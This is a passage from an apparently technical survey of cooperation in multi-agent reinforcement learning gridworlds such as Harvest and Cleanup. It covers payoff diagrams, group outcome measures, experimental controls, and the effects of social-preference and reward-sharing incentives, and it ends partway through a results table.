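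Researchers can also classify agents by setting thresholds on a measure of behavior. Under the definition of Leibo and colleagues, agents whose firing rate is below one threshold could count as cooperators, and those whose rate is above a higher threshold as defectors. Agents in between count as neither. Moving the thresholds changes the averages, and if the thresholds are far apart, the comparison covers only the extremes, which may be far from any choice a typical agent faces.

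It helps to have a reason for choosing a cutoff. For a simulated shared resource, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) sets the cutoff at the harvest the resource can sustain and counts policies that take more on average as defecting. A comparable cutoff for Cleanup would be an equal share of the necessary work, or about 100 cells cleaned by each of five players in 1,000 steps. This cutoff also has a drawback, because it labels an agent a defector if it picks apples while a partner specializes in cleaning.

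Researchers can also keep the world the same and change the agents' goals. SocialJax trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their own individual rewards. OpenSocialJax used one language model, GPT-6-Luna, for both roles, and its prompt told the model that it cared either about the whole group or only about its own score. The resulting diagrams show what each role earns, but not which role the model would adopt without the instruction.

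### When diagrams disagree

Two studies reached different conclusions about worlds with the same names. Willis and colleagues found that defecting in Commons Harvest always gave an agent more reward, however many others cooperated. Guo and colleagues, the SocialJax researchers, found only fear in their open version, so an agent did better to cooperate if everyone else did. The two groups used different policies and somewhat different versions of the world, so it is hard to say which difference led to the conflicting results.

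The likely cause is clearer in Externality Mushrooms. SocialJax's diagram shows a dilemma with fear. In the diagram of Willis and colleagues, the group's total is highest when one player defects, which breaks their first condition, and agents generally do better by cooperating. Eating a green mushroom benefits everyone and makes more green ones grow. When other agents eat those, the first agent gets a share of the reward. But these rewards arrive many steps later, and agents that started training in a full group never discovered them. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned little. Agents that trained alone at first, with other players joining one at a time, learned to eat green ones. The supposed defectors were therefore earning less than they could have. A similar failure to learn may have produced the dilemma in SocialJax, though its rules are slightly different.

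Even the meaning of "defector" varies between studies. In the altered version of Cleanup from 2018, defectors could not clean at all. In the work of Willis and colleagues, defectors did clean, but they usually waited until the river was dirtier.

In Cleanup, everyone earns 0 if nobody cleans and nobody imposes fines, so an agent that cleans alone cannot do worse. Fear should therefore be absent when the defectors never clean. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in the OpenSocialJax version. A lone cleaner earned more than a defector among defectors, but an agent earned more by free riding on four cleaners than by joining them.

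Payoffs also change as agents learn, so a diagram from one stage of training may not describe the incentives at another. Perolat and colleagues drew diagrams comparing players that used the time-out beam with players that did not. After 500 episodes of training, each player that gave up the beam lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000, using the beam gave a player a higher return whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to use it. The average return, however, was highest when seven players did not use it.

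### Four measures of the outcome

Perolat and colleagues also introduced four measures of how a group fares. In the formulas below, R_i is agent i's return, N is the number of agents and T is the number of steps in an episode. Researchers average each measure over many episodes.

**Efficiency** is the group's total return per step:

U = (R_1 + … + R_N) / T

The original text calls U an average over players, but the formula divides the total by the number of steps. If five agents each collect 20 apples in 1,000 steps, the total is 100, the average per player is 20 and U is 0.1. Papers plot all three, so it helps to check the units before comparing results.

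Efficiency can understate a harvest when agents fine one another, because fines reduce reward. In some Harvest experiments by Hughes and colleagues, agents preserved the orchard by fining overharvesters, but the group lost a large part of its gains to the fines. Counting apples separately from reward shows the size of the harvest before fines.

**Equality** is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

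E = 1 − (sum of |R_i − R_j| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × total return)

If five agents have returns of 40, 40, 10, 5 and 5, the absolute differences between pairs sum to 210, or 420 when each pair is counted in both orders, as the formula requires. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000, so E = 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. E is 1 when all returns are equal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes 0 as the value when one agent takes everything, but this formula gives 1/N in that case, or 0.2 for five agents.

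The equality measure is unreliable when there is little to share. If five agents eat only two apples in total, equality cannot exceed 0.4, however fairly they behave. Fines can also make returns negative, and equality is undefined if the returns sum to zero.

**Sustainability** is the average time step at which agents earn rewards, calculated for each agent and then averaged across agents. In a 1,000-step episode, steady harvesting gives about 500, while stripping the orchard evenly over the first 100 steps gives about 50. Random agents that find apples throughout the episode also score about 500. In Cleanup, a high score can even be a bad sign, because a group that takes 400 steps to get the river clean enough and then harvests steadily scores about 700.

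**Peace** is the average number of agents not in a time-out:

P = (NT − total steps that agents spend in time-outs) / T

With twelve agents, the measure has a maximum of 12, and a single 25-step time-out in 1,000 steps lowers it by 0.025. The measure does not count fines, so researchers need to count the hits in worlds that have them.

None of these measures is enough by itself. In the experiments of Perolat and colleagues, efficiency and sustainability recovered after a collapse while peace kept falling, which suggests that time-outs, not restraint, were protecting the orchard. Equality can also decline unnoticed. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports that in one version of its method, agents trained only for the group's efficiency achieved it while equality steadily fell. When the researchers trained for efficiency multiplied by equality, equality ended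 up high.

### Measuring conduct directly

Outcome measures describe what happened to the group. Researchers count particular actions or their immediate effects to find out who contributed, held back or did harm. The measures for Gathering and Wolfpack below come from Leibo and colleagues, and most of the others come from SocialJax, by Guo and colleagues.

| World | Direct measure | How it can mislead |
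|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Shots fired while both players are in play | Agents have no reason to fire when apples are plentiful |
| Wolfpack | Wolves present at each capture | Two wolves may arrive together by chance |
| Harvest | Apples left on the map | Agents may be unable to find or reach them |
| Cleanup | Waste cells cleaned | A willing agent may aim badly |
| Coins | Coins of the agent's own color | A fast agent takes more of both colors |
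| Coop Mining | Gold mined | A willing agent may find no partner |
| Externality Mushrooms | Blue mushrooms eaten | Eating them can benefit the eater later |
| Gift Refinement | Tokens received | The count reflects the giver's trust |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Cooperation tokens collected | Defection tokens may be harder to reach |

A count of cooperative acts often needs to be compared with the total number of acts. In Coins, SocialJax agents trained on their own reward took about 101 coins of their own color, more than half the 164 taken by agents trained on the common reward. But the selfish agents' return was only 39, and since each coin of the wrong color lowers the pair's combined return by one point, they must also have taken about 62 of those. About 62% of their coins were therefore their own color, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore color. For the common-reward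 agents, the share was essentially 100%.

The number of apples left on the map can be just as misleading. In the open version of Harvest, agents with a strongly altruistic intrinsic reward left about 38 apples, compared with 24 for agents trained on the common reward, but their return was much lower, at about 255 against 420. Guo and colleagues explain that such agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and in extreme cases pick none. The uneaten apples then benefit nobody. The OpenSocialJax version uses the orchard's lifetime, the step at which the last apple disappears. This is easier to interpret, but an orchard with only one apple left still counts as alive.

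### Who does the cleaning?

The number of waste cells cleaned shows how much a group contributes but not how it divides the work. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate the effective number of cleaners, where s_i is agent i's share of the team's cleaning:

effective number = 1 / (s_1² + … + s_N²)

The result is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. Shares of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 give 1 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 2.17. Three agents do some cleaning, but the work is about as concentrated as if two did equal amounts. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* instead applies the equality measure to labor. That measure would give these shares a score of 0.40.

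A low number of cleaners may mean free riding or a sensible division of labor, in which skilled cleaners stay at the river while others pick apples. Guo and colleagues also looked at total cleaning to distinguish the two. As cleaning became concentrated in fewer agents, teams of Claude Opus 5.5 kept total cleaning and returns high, which suggests specialization. Teams of GPT-6-Sol cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which suggests free riding. Qwen3.5-4B was the only model whose number of cleaners rose over the trials, apparently because its agents were slow to learn how the tools worked.

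Even an efficient division of labor can be unfair. In one trial, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without firing its beam or entering the river, while a teammate cleared 49 cells and ate nothing. One trial can't show whether this is exploitation, because the two could swap roles in the next. Researchers need to compare each agent's cleaning with its return over more than one episode.

Agents may also take turns within an episode. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured turn-taking from the order in which players entered the river to clean. It also measured territoriality, the extent to which players kept to separate parts of the river. In the experiment, 120 people played Clean Up in groups of five, either with distinct colors and visible contribution records or anonymously. When people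 could identify each other, they cleaned more, took turns more and were less territorial. Artificial agents with an intrinsic reward for reputation showed the same pattern.

When agents take turns cleaning, the effective number of cleaners depends on the period over which it is measured. If five agents rotate so that one is always cleaning, the number is close to 1 over any short period and close to 5 over the whole episode. A paper that reports the number should state the period.

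### Controls

Four inexpensive controls rule out many of these misreadings.

A run with one agent separates poor learning and impatience from a conflict of interest, and it also gives a minimum for what a group could achieve. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues found that seven agents trained on a shared reward collected less than one agent alone. The seven would have collected more if six had stood idle in a corner, so their result was well short of the best possible cooperation.

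The test needs adjusting for Clean Up, where pollution normally appears faster than one agent can remove it. Willis and colleagues scaled the growth of both apples and pollution to the number of players, so a lone agent faced one-seventh of the usual rates. While tuning the learning settings, they also capped pollution at 40% so that any cleaning would make some apples grow. Without the cap, an agent may have to clean for many steps before it sees any benefit.

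A **scripted greedy policy** eats every apple as soon as it can, so its score shows what a group earns without restraint. In Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest, all eight language models scored above this baseline, but only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol were clearly ahead. A scripted cooperator, such as one that never takes the last three apples in a patch, would be a useful second baseline. If it fails too, the map may be at fault.

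Comparing trained agents with random ones shows how much apparently good conduct could come from incompetence. Random movement can also leave an orchard full, so a full orchard isn't enough to show restraint. The trained agents should also be able to strip a patch quickly when it is about to disappear anyway, for example near the end of an episode, and should hold back when the apples can still regrow. In Cleanup, random agents show how much waste agents clear by accident.

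Measuring conduct requires several training runs, because agents in one run learn from each other and even a thousand episodes from that run are evidence about only one group. In the Schelling diagrams for Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues averaged 225 episodes for each mix of players, but took their cooperators from one run and their defectors from another. Their estimates are precise for those agents but don't show how much the results would differ with another pair of runs.

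Results can vary widely between runs. When Willis and colleagues had agents in Commons Harvest share part of their rewards, the group's total reward under one setting averaged 208 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 231. A spread that wide suggests that some groups did well while others collapsed, in which case the average describes neither outcome. Five runs per condition is a reasonable minimum, and so few are easy to plot separately.

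## What self-interested agents learn

The agents in this section learn only from their own rewards, with no added penalty for unfairness or bonus for helping. Any restraint, attack or contribution therefore comes from the rules of the world, the learning algorithm and the behavior of the other agents.

### Attacking for apples

Leibo and colleagues trained agents in Gathering and Wolfpack for 40 million steps with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to produce the estimates Q(o, a). Each agent had a small network with two layers of 32 units and learned from random samples of its recent experiences, stored in a buffer that held 100,000 by default. The share of its actions chosen at random fell from 100% at the start of training to 10% by the end.

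In Gathering, agents fired more often when apples were slow to return and when a successful attack removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Later changes in the firing rate were nearly always increases.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose apples appear at a rate of 0.2 per step and two agents share them equally. An agent that spends 10 steps hunting its rival gives up 1 apple. If the attack removes the rival for 25 steps, the attacker gains the rival's share of 2.5 apples and comes out 1.5 ahead. If the removal lasted only 5 steps, the attacker would gain 0.5 apples and end up with a net loss. Now suppose that one apple appears per step and an agent can pick at most one every two steps. The attacker then gains nothing from the rival's absence and loses the 5 apples it could have picked while hunting.

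Firing was also a defense. An agent that never fired at an aggressive rival spent much of the game in time-outs. When both agents were aggressive, they took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples.

Patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, fired more. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because an attack takes time now and brings apples later. Patience made no difference when apples were so plentiful that one agent could not keep up with them. The researchers do not explain why more patient wolves also hunted alone more often. In Harvest, by contrast, an agent needs patience to gain anything from sparing an apple. The effect of patience on cooperation therefore depends on whether the delayed reward comes from restraint or from attack.

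A buffer ten times larger reduced defection in both games. It gave agents more experience of each other's behavior, which improved their dodging more than their aim in Gathering and helped them learn to hunt together in Wolfpack.

### Are more capable agents kinder?

Leibo and colleagues also compared two network sizes. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, apparently because they used the extra capacity to learn the harder skill in each game.

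This experiment suggests that the effect of intelligence on cooperation may depend on which behavior is harder to carry out in a particular world. In Cleanup, for example, contributing takes more skill than waiting in the orchard, so more capable agents might contribute more, provided that contributing is rewarded. The experiment does not support the general claim that more intelligent agents will be kinder because they will see the benefits of cooperation, or the claim that they will be crueler because they will be better at exploiting others.

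The evidence comes from only two two-player games, and both networks were tiny by current standards. The explanation also applies to agents still learning the necessary skills, but once an agent can do both things well, the payoffs probably matter more than the difficulty.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues used the same algorithm to train twelve agents, all armed with the time-out beam, in their large open orchard. The group went through three phases, which the researchers named naivety, tragedy and maturity.

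At first, agents wandered and ate any apples they found. They gradually learned to head for areas with more apples, and they stopped using the beam because it gained them nothing. By about episode 900, they were picking apples faster than the orchard could recover. At the worst point, the orchard was bare by about halfway through each episode, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when agents moved at random. The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500 and eventually rose slightly above its original level.

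The recovery came from the beam, which agents used to remove rivals temporarily. When apples were very scarce, an agent could gain by removing a rival that was about to take one. Agents learned to do this first in extreme scarcity and then in increasingly plentiful conditions. The constant time-outs reduced the number of agents eating, so the orchard could survive without any agent learning to hold back. One hit every five steps, for example, would keep five of the twelve agents out of the game on average.

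Perolat and colleagues tested this by disabling the beam. Without it, the agents harvested much less sustainably and often exhausted the apples before the episode ended. The comparison supports the conclusion that learning preserved the orchard when agents could reduce the number of harvesters. This is narrower than the paper's suggestion that trial-and-error learning may be a powerful way to promote sustainable use of a commons.

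Restraint is hard to learn in a group because each agent bears only part of the loss from overharvesting. Suppose taking an apple now reduces the group's future harvest by L apples, after discounting, and the loss falls equally on N agents. The agent that takes the apple gains 1 and loses L/N, so it gains overall whenever N is greater than L. If L is 4.5, a selfish agent should spare the apple in a group of four and take it in a group of five.

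Willis and colleagues observed a threshold of this kind in Commons Harvest. They started with one agent and added others one at a time, training for 9,000 episodes at each stage. The orchard stayed productive in all five training runs with two to four agents, but performance collapsed with five to seven. The agents had already learned to harvest sustainably in smaller groups, so ignorance of how apples regrow probably doesn't explain the collapse.

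### Territory and inequality

If one agent can keep the others out of an area, it suffers the whole loss from overharvesting there and has a reason to avoid it. The lone armed agent described in the first section could do this, and it kept its territory productive, while the eleven unarmed agents generally stripped the rest of the map.

Perolat and colleagues also armed all twelve agents and varied the walls. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one was richer. Early leaders had no lasting advantage on maps with several entrances to each region or no interior walls. All the agents had the same abilities, so the inequality came from the walls and from who happened to learn first.

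### Newer algorithms

Later researchers have mostly replaced deep Q-learning with methods that adjust the policy directly. The most common is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from recent experience and limits how far each update can change the policy. Agents trained with PPO reproduce the collapse much more reliably than the recovery.

*Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* compared deep Q-learning and PPO in an orchard where agents could use a beam to put rivals in time-out. With deep Q-learning, the agents went through collapse and recovery as in 2017, though the comparison shows only one run. With PPO, they overharvested and never recovered, even with prolonged training and across various settings, so the beam does not guarantee recovery.

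The paper suggests that the buffer used in deep Q-learning may explain the difference. Once PPO agents strip the orchard in every episode, they can learn only from experiences of a stripped orchard, whereas a buffer can keep some from before the collapse. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper does not report results for PPO with a buffer. The two methods also explore differently. Deep Q-learning agents in the 2017 experiments always took some random actions, while a PPO agent tries fewer alternatives as its policy becomes more certain.

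Hughes and colleagues had already found that self-interested agents failed in Harvest when trained with another method that adjusts the policy directly. These agents could fine but not remove each other, so they could not have recovered in the way Perolat and colleagues saw.

Guo and colleagues made the widest comparison, training PPO agents in all nine SocialJax worlds. They trained one set on their own rewards and another on the group's total. The table gives the average group return.

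| World | Own reward | Common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 67 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 71 | 338 |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 342 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 970 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 726 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 232 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 227 |

Agents trained on their own rewards earned less than agents trained on a common reward in every environment, but the gap varied widely. They earned more than half of the common-reward total in Coop Mining, Externality Mushrooms and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, where a joint or helpful act brings an immediate reward. They earned about a sixth of it in the open orchard and nothing in Clean Up.

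The three Harvest results also limit what we can conclude from the earlier work on territories. Self-interested agents earned hardly more in the closed version, which has rooms an agent could defend, than in the open version. If an agent had held a room and harvested it sustainably, the total should have been much higher. Agents still have to discover private management even when defensible rooms make it possible.

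Results can also depend on details unrelated to incentives. Guo and colleagues found almost no difference between agents that shared one neural network and agents with separate ones. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), however, agents in Commons Harvest collected less when their networks had a memory of earlier observations. Doubling the length of training made little difference for most of them. One type of agent fought continually with beams when the researchers lowered a setting that encourages random exploration. These agents had social motives as well as their own rewards, so they are not evidence about pure self-interest.

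### Why the river stays dirty

In Cleanup, self-interested agents did not learn to keep the river clean enough for a good harvest in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, and they earned nothing in Guo and colleagues' experiments. Several obstacles together cause this failure.

1. At the start no apples grow, so cleaning earns the same as any other movement, which is nothing. An agent has to reach the river and clear waste by chance, often enough for apples to start growing.
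2. The apples appear in another part of the map. By the time the cleaner reaches them, it has taken many other actions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them led to the reward. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.
3. Agents already in the orchard pick most of the new apples. Their reward reinforces waiting there.
4. An agent may find apples because it cleaned or because someone else did. Its own cleaning therefore explains little of the variation in its reward.
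5. As more agents learn to wait, the river fills with waste and the rewards disappear. The agents then have no rewards from which to learn to clean again.

Because its benefits are delayed and shared, cleaning looks far less valuable to the cleaner than it is to the group. Suppose that clearing some waste produces apples 50 steps later and that five agents share them equally. With a discount factor of 0.99, each apple is worth about 0.6 of an apple picked now, and the cleaner's share of that is about 0.12. Cleaning would have to produce more than eight apples to be worth as much to the cleaner as picking one immediately. In practice, the cleaner probably gets less than an equal share because it starts farther from the orchard.

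Free riding can prevent stable cooperation even without a delay. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trained ten independent learners in a one-step public goods game. A contributor pays 1 to add 3 to a pot, which all participants share equally. Defectors share the pot without paying, and agents that stay out receive 1. With ten participants, a contributor's own share of the 3 it adds is only 0.3, so defecting earns more than contributing.

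In all three runs, cooperation rose and fell in cycles. Defectors replaced contributors, and then agents left the game for the certain payoff of 1. Contributors could then return because, when only one or two agents take part, a contributor gets back at least 1.5 for the 1 it puts in. As more agents join, contributing is once again no longer worthwhile.

Willis and colleagues removed a different obstacle, lack of skill, by starting their Clean Up agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest. In a recorded episode after training with seven players, three agents cleaned the river at the beginning, left for the orchard once apples appeared, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. Self-interested agents can therefore clean when they know how and have no apples to pick. The agents in SocialJax probably got zero return largely because they failed to discover cleaning, while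 the late cleaning here looks more like free riding.

A smaller group also helps, because each agent gets a larger share of the benefit. In the two-player Cleanup experiments of *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, which used ten runs per method, one baseline agent learned to clean while the other free-rode. One agent had enough reason to clean, but the pair never found the more productive arrangement in which both contributed, so their combined return was still low.

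### Learning to trade

Self-interested agents can learn to cooperate when the agents they help soon help them back. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) places four PPO agents in a world with fruit on one side and greens on the other. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step while eating both foods and 0.1 while eating only one. At night, it loses reward unless it stays near a campfire in the middle. Agents can put food down and pick it up, but they have no action for trading.

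For much of training, each agent collected one kind of food and waited out the night by the fire. After about 55,000 training iterations, the agents began to exchange food. Two agents would stand a short distance apart, each drop half a unit, and swap places to collect what the other had left. In four of five runs, the agents formed two trading pairs and eventually exchanged about nine units of each food over three nights.

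The researchers tested these exchanges by controlling one partner and trying to cheat, either by picking their own offer back up or by trying to take the other agent's food without leaving anything. The other agent recovered its food every time. Its offer depended on getting something back, and it could check for that within a few steps. In Cleanup, an agent has no comparable way to withhold apples from agents that do not clean.

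The campfire mattered because it kept the same agents together with little else to do. When Garbus and Pollack removed the penalty for darkness, agents sometimes gave away food they did not need but rarely received anything in return. Even with the penalty, trade took so long to appear that a researcher who stopped at 50,000 iterations would have concluded that these agents do not trade.

In the fifth run, by contrast, one agent gathered both foods for itself, and another dropped some greens to draw a third away before trading with the fourth. When the researchers prevented this gift, the third agent got in the way of the trade. Garbus and Pollack call the pattern tolerated theft, after a hypothesis about why animals let others take their food. It recurred in three of ten further runs with unequal supplies of fruit and greens. The same rules and motives could lead agents to trade equally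 or to do something like giving away food to be left alone.

### "Aggression", "greed" and "tragedy"

Researchers' terms for these results, such as "aggression," describe what the agents did to others but also suggest motives that the algorithms do not contain. Since a hit carries no reward in Gathering or in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the estimated value of firing rises only if more apples tend to follow. The orchard agents stopped firing while apples were plentiful and resumed when apples were scarce, whereas agents with a drive to attack would have kept firing even when they gained nothing.

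Self-interested agents are indifferent to how much others collect because their rewards do not depend on it, so "greed" is a misleading word for their behavior if it implies wanting more than others have. This indifference leads an agent to take a coin even when doing so reduces another player's reward by 2, and to leave apples unpicked when it has an orchard to itself. It also differs from spite, since a spiteful agent in Coins would favor coins of the other player's color, and the self-interested agents in SocialJax did not.

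"Tragedy" usually refers to a group whose members each act sensibly but together ruin a resource. This partly describes self-interested agents, since each adjusts its policy to increase its own return given what the others are currently doing. Nothing in the algorithm tracks the group's total return, which can fall even as every agent becomes more skilled. But a collapse can also come from steep discounting or poor learning, so it is important to check the single-agent control before calling it a tragedy.

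"Maturity" is the most misleading of the paper's terms, because the agents had learned from the collapse to shoot each other more often, not to look after the orchard. Without their beams, they would probably strip the trees again, because their training had given them little reason to leave an apple uneaten.

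## Adding social motives and sanctions

Self-interested agents strip orchards and leave rivers dirty because most of the harm falls on others. Researchers have mostly tried to change this by adding an intrinsic reward that depends on how well others do or how others judge the agent's conduct. Some of these motives also give agents a reason to punish. The methods differ in how much of the cooperation the designer writes into the reward and how much the agents have to learn.

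### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues adapted a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, whose model explains why people in laboratory games often give up money to avoid unequal outcomes. In a group of N players, player i's utility is

U_i = r_i − α_i/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β_i/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the player's own payoff, and both sums run over all the other players j. The first sum measures how far others are ahead, and α_i sets how heavily the player is penalized for that. The second measures how far others are behind, and β_i weights that penalty. Hughes and colleagues loosely call the two penalties envy and guilt.

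The formula needs a change before it works in a gridworld. Two agents seldom eat at the same step, so an agent that compared rewards step by step would incur guilt every time it ate. The researchers therefore gave each agent j a smoothed reward:

e_j(t) = γλ × e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t)

An apple adds 1 to this total, which is multiplied by γλ at each step, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting the designer chooses. The penalties compare these smoothed rewards instead of the immediate ones. The guilt term in the paper's gridworld version has the wrong subscripts, so a reimplementation needs the one from the general formula above.

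The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even this small guilt weight matters, because the penalty applies at every step until the apple has faded from the agent's smoothed total. If γλ were 0.95, one apple would add about 20 to the sum of an agent's smoothed rewards over time. For an agent ahead of everyone else, the added guilt penalty would be 0.05 × 20 = 1 before discounting, which would cancel the reward from the apple.

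Guilt also depends on how many others cooperate. In the five-player example used earlier to check for a dilemma, a player gains 5 by defecting and ends up 15 ahead of every cooperator. If none of the other four cooperate, a defector is ahead of nobody and guilt has no effect. If x of them cooperate, guilt subtracts β/4 × 15x from the defector's reward, which exceeds the gain of 5 only when βx is greater than 4/3. With β = 0.5, at least three of the others have to cooperate before guilt makes cooperation worthwhile.

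The experiments fit this pattern. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents collected many apples, with two agents doing most of the cleaning, but guilt worked only when much of the group had it. It helped much less in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way to reduce guilt in Cleanup, because it makes apples grow for agents who are behind. In Harvest, the guilt penalty depends on where the apples happen to be, so agents learn little from it about which ones to spare.

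Envy had the opposite effect. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard alive, because it fined the agents that overharvested. Suppose an agent with α = 5 has four rivals, each 8 points ahead. Envy subtracts 5/4 × 32 = 40 from its reward per step. If it fines one rival, it loses 1 point and falls a point further behind the other three, but the fined rival loses 50 and is no longer ahead. The envy penalty drops to 5/4 × 27 = 33.75. Fining a rival therefore benefits an envious agent immediately, while a selfish agent would lose a point for no immediate gain. However, the group loses much of its reward to fines.

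Envy did not help in Cleanup. A fine can make waiting in the orchard less attractive without making cleaning more attractive. Envy may even discourage contribution, since a lone cooperator in the five-player example ends up 15 behind everyone else.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the intrinsic reward, and its benefit to cooperation disappeared. The guilt and envy penalties seem to help largely because they give agents a training signal soon after the act, whereas the river gets dirty or the orchard goes bare much later.

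These motives had other effects in simpler games. In one, two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button to send its uneaten apples to the other. Guilty agents pressed it more often than selfish ones, even though it could only reduce their own harvest. In another, an agent could destroy the apples of a partner that had started with twice as many. Envious agents did so and gained no apples by it, so the motive that had protected the orchard in Harvest only destroyed food in this game.

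A later comparison casts some doubt on how easily the main result carries over. In *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi, 2023), inequity-averse agents collected less than agents without the motive (402 against 471 in Cleanup and 495 against 622 in Harvest). However, the paper describes these agents as guilty but gives a positive weight only to α, the envy weight in its own formula, so it may have tested a very weak form of envy instead.

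### Preferring a particular split

Psychologists describe people's social value orientation by how they like to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into an intrinsic reward by expressing each division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

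The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if it gets nothing while the others get something. Each agent has a target angle θ_SVO and learns from

U_i = r_i − w × |θ_SVO − θ|

where w sets the cost of missing the target. An agent that collects three apples while the others average one is at about 18°, well short of a 45° target.

Because the angle depends only on proportions, an equal split of a tiny harvest satisfies a 45° target as well as an equal split of a large one. This may help explain why groups of only 45° agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

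A 0° target is also different from having no social motive, although researchers call it "individualistic". An agent with this target loses reward as the others' share grows. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found that 0° agents earned 210 in Coop Mining and 6 in Externality Mushrooms, while agents trained only on their own reward earned 446 and 232. A selfish baseline therefore requires leaving out the intrinsic reward.

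McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, drawing five agents for each episode. In some populations, all agents shared a single target, while in others the targets were scattered around an average. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples, where a patch dies when an agent eats the last apple in it.

| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: return | Cleanup: equality |
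|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Complete altruists produced large but very unequal harvests. Every agent preferred that others eat the apples, but some agents still had to eat them. Most agents worked for the group, and a few ended up with most of the reward.

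The researchers conclude that diversity helps, since mixed populations avoided this problem. But they trained no uniform population at 75°, so their design does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. Mixed and uniform populations can be compared directly only at 45°, where mixing made almost no difference to the harvest in Cleanup. In the SocialJax version, groups in which every agent had a target of 67.5° earned 1,060 in Clean Up, so a group can do well there without diversity. The 75° populations may do better because they stop short of complete altruism, which leaves cleaners some reason to eat.

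The motive also changed agents' behavior in ways that the reward formula does not specify. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each world over 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, they were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch and kept farther from other agents, which reduced the pressure on each patch.

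### Sharing rewards

Willis and colleagues used a simpler method, reward exchange. Each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1 agents, so it learns from

R′_i = s × R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ R_j

with the sum over the other agents. At s = 1, agents are purely self-interested. At s = 1/n, each receives an equal part of the group's total.

In the five-player example, a player that cooperates instead of defecting loses 5 and gives each of the other four 10, or 40 in total. After the exchange, its own reward changes by

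−5s + (1 − s)/4 × 40 = 10 − 15s

Cooperation is therefore in an agent's interest once agents keep less than two-thirds of their own reward. At exactly two-thirds, a point earned by another player is worth one-eighth as much to an agent as a point of its own.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls this threshold the self-interest level of a game. The lower the level, the stronger the temptation to defect and the more agents need to care about each other. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the level, so it can be used to compare worlds with different scoring.

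No one can calculate the level of a gridworld directly, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with seven self-interested agents and lowered s in stages until the group was close to its best performance. Starting from selfish habits made the test harder, because agents had to abandon a bad arrangement as well as find a better one.

The threshold was between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Each agent had to value another's apple at roughly two-fifths to one-half of its own, far more than the one-eighth in the five-player example. Agents that had trained alone, and so had no selfish habits toward others, learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing, though more slowly. Rescuing a group that already overharvests seems to be harder than preventing a group from starting to overharvest.

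The exchange also changed how the group worked in Clean Up. Three agents had previously cleaned only when no apples were growing. In a recording made after the exchange, one of them cleaned full time, picked no apples, and lived on its share of what the others picked.

Guo and colleagues trained agents in all nine SocialJax worlds with different amounts of reward sharing. The column headings below show how much another agent's reward counts relative to an agent's own, so 0.25 means a quarter as much and 1 means a common reward. The entries are average group returns. Bold marks the least sharing that came within 5% of the best result.

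| World | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 93 | **162** | 163 | 164 |
| Commons Harvest: Open | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 191 | 311 | **323** | 338 |
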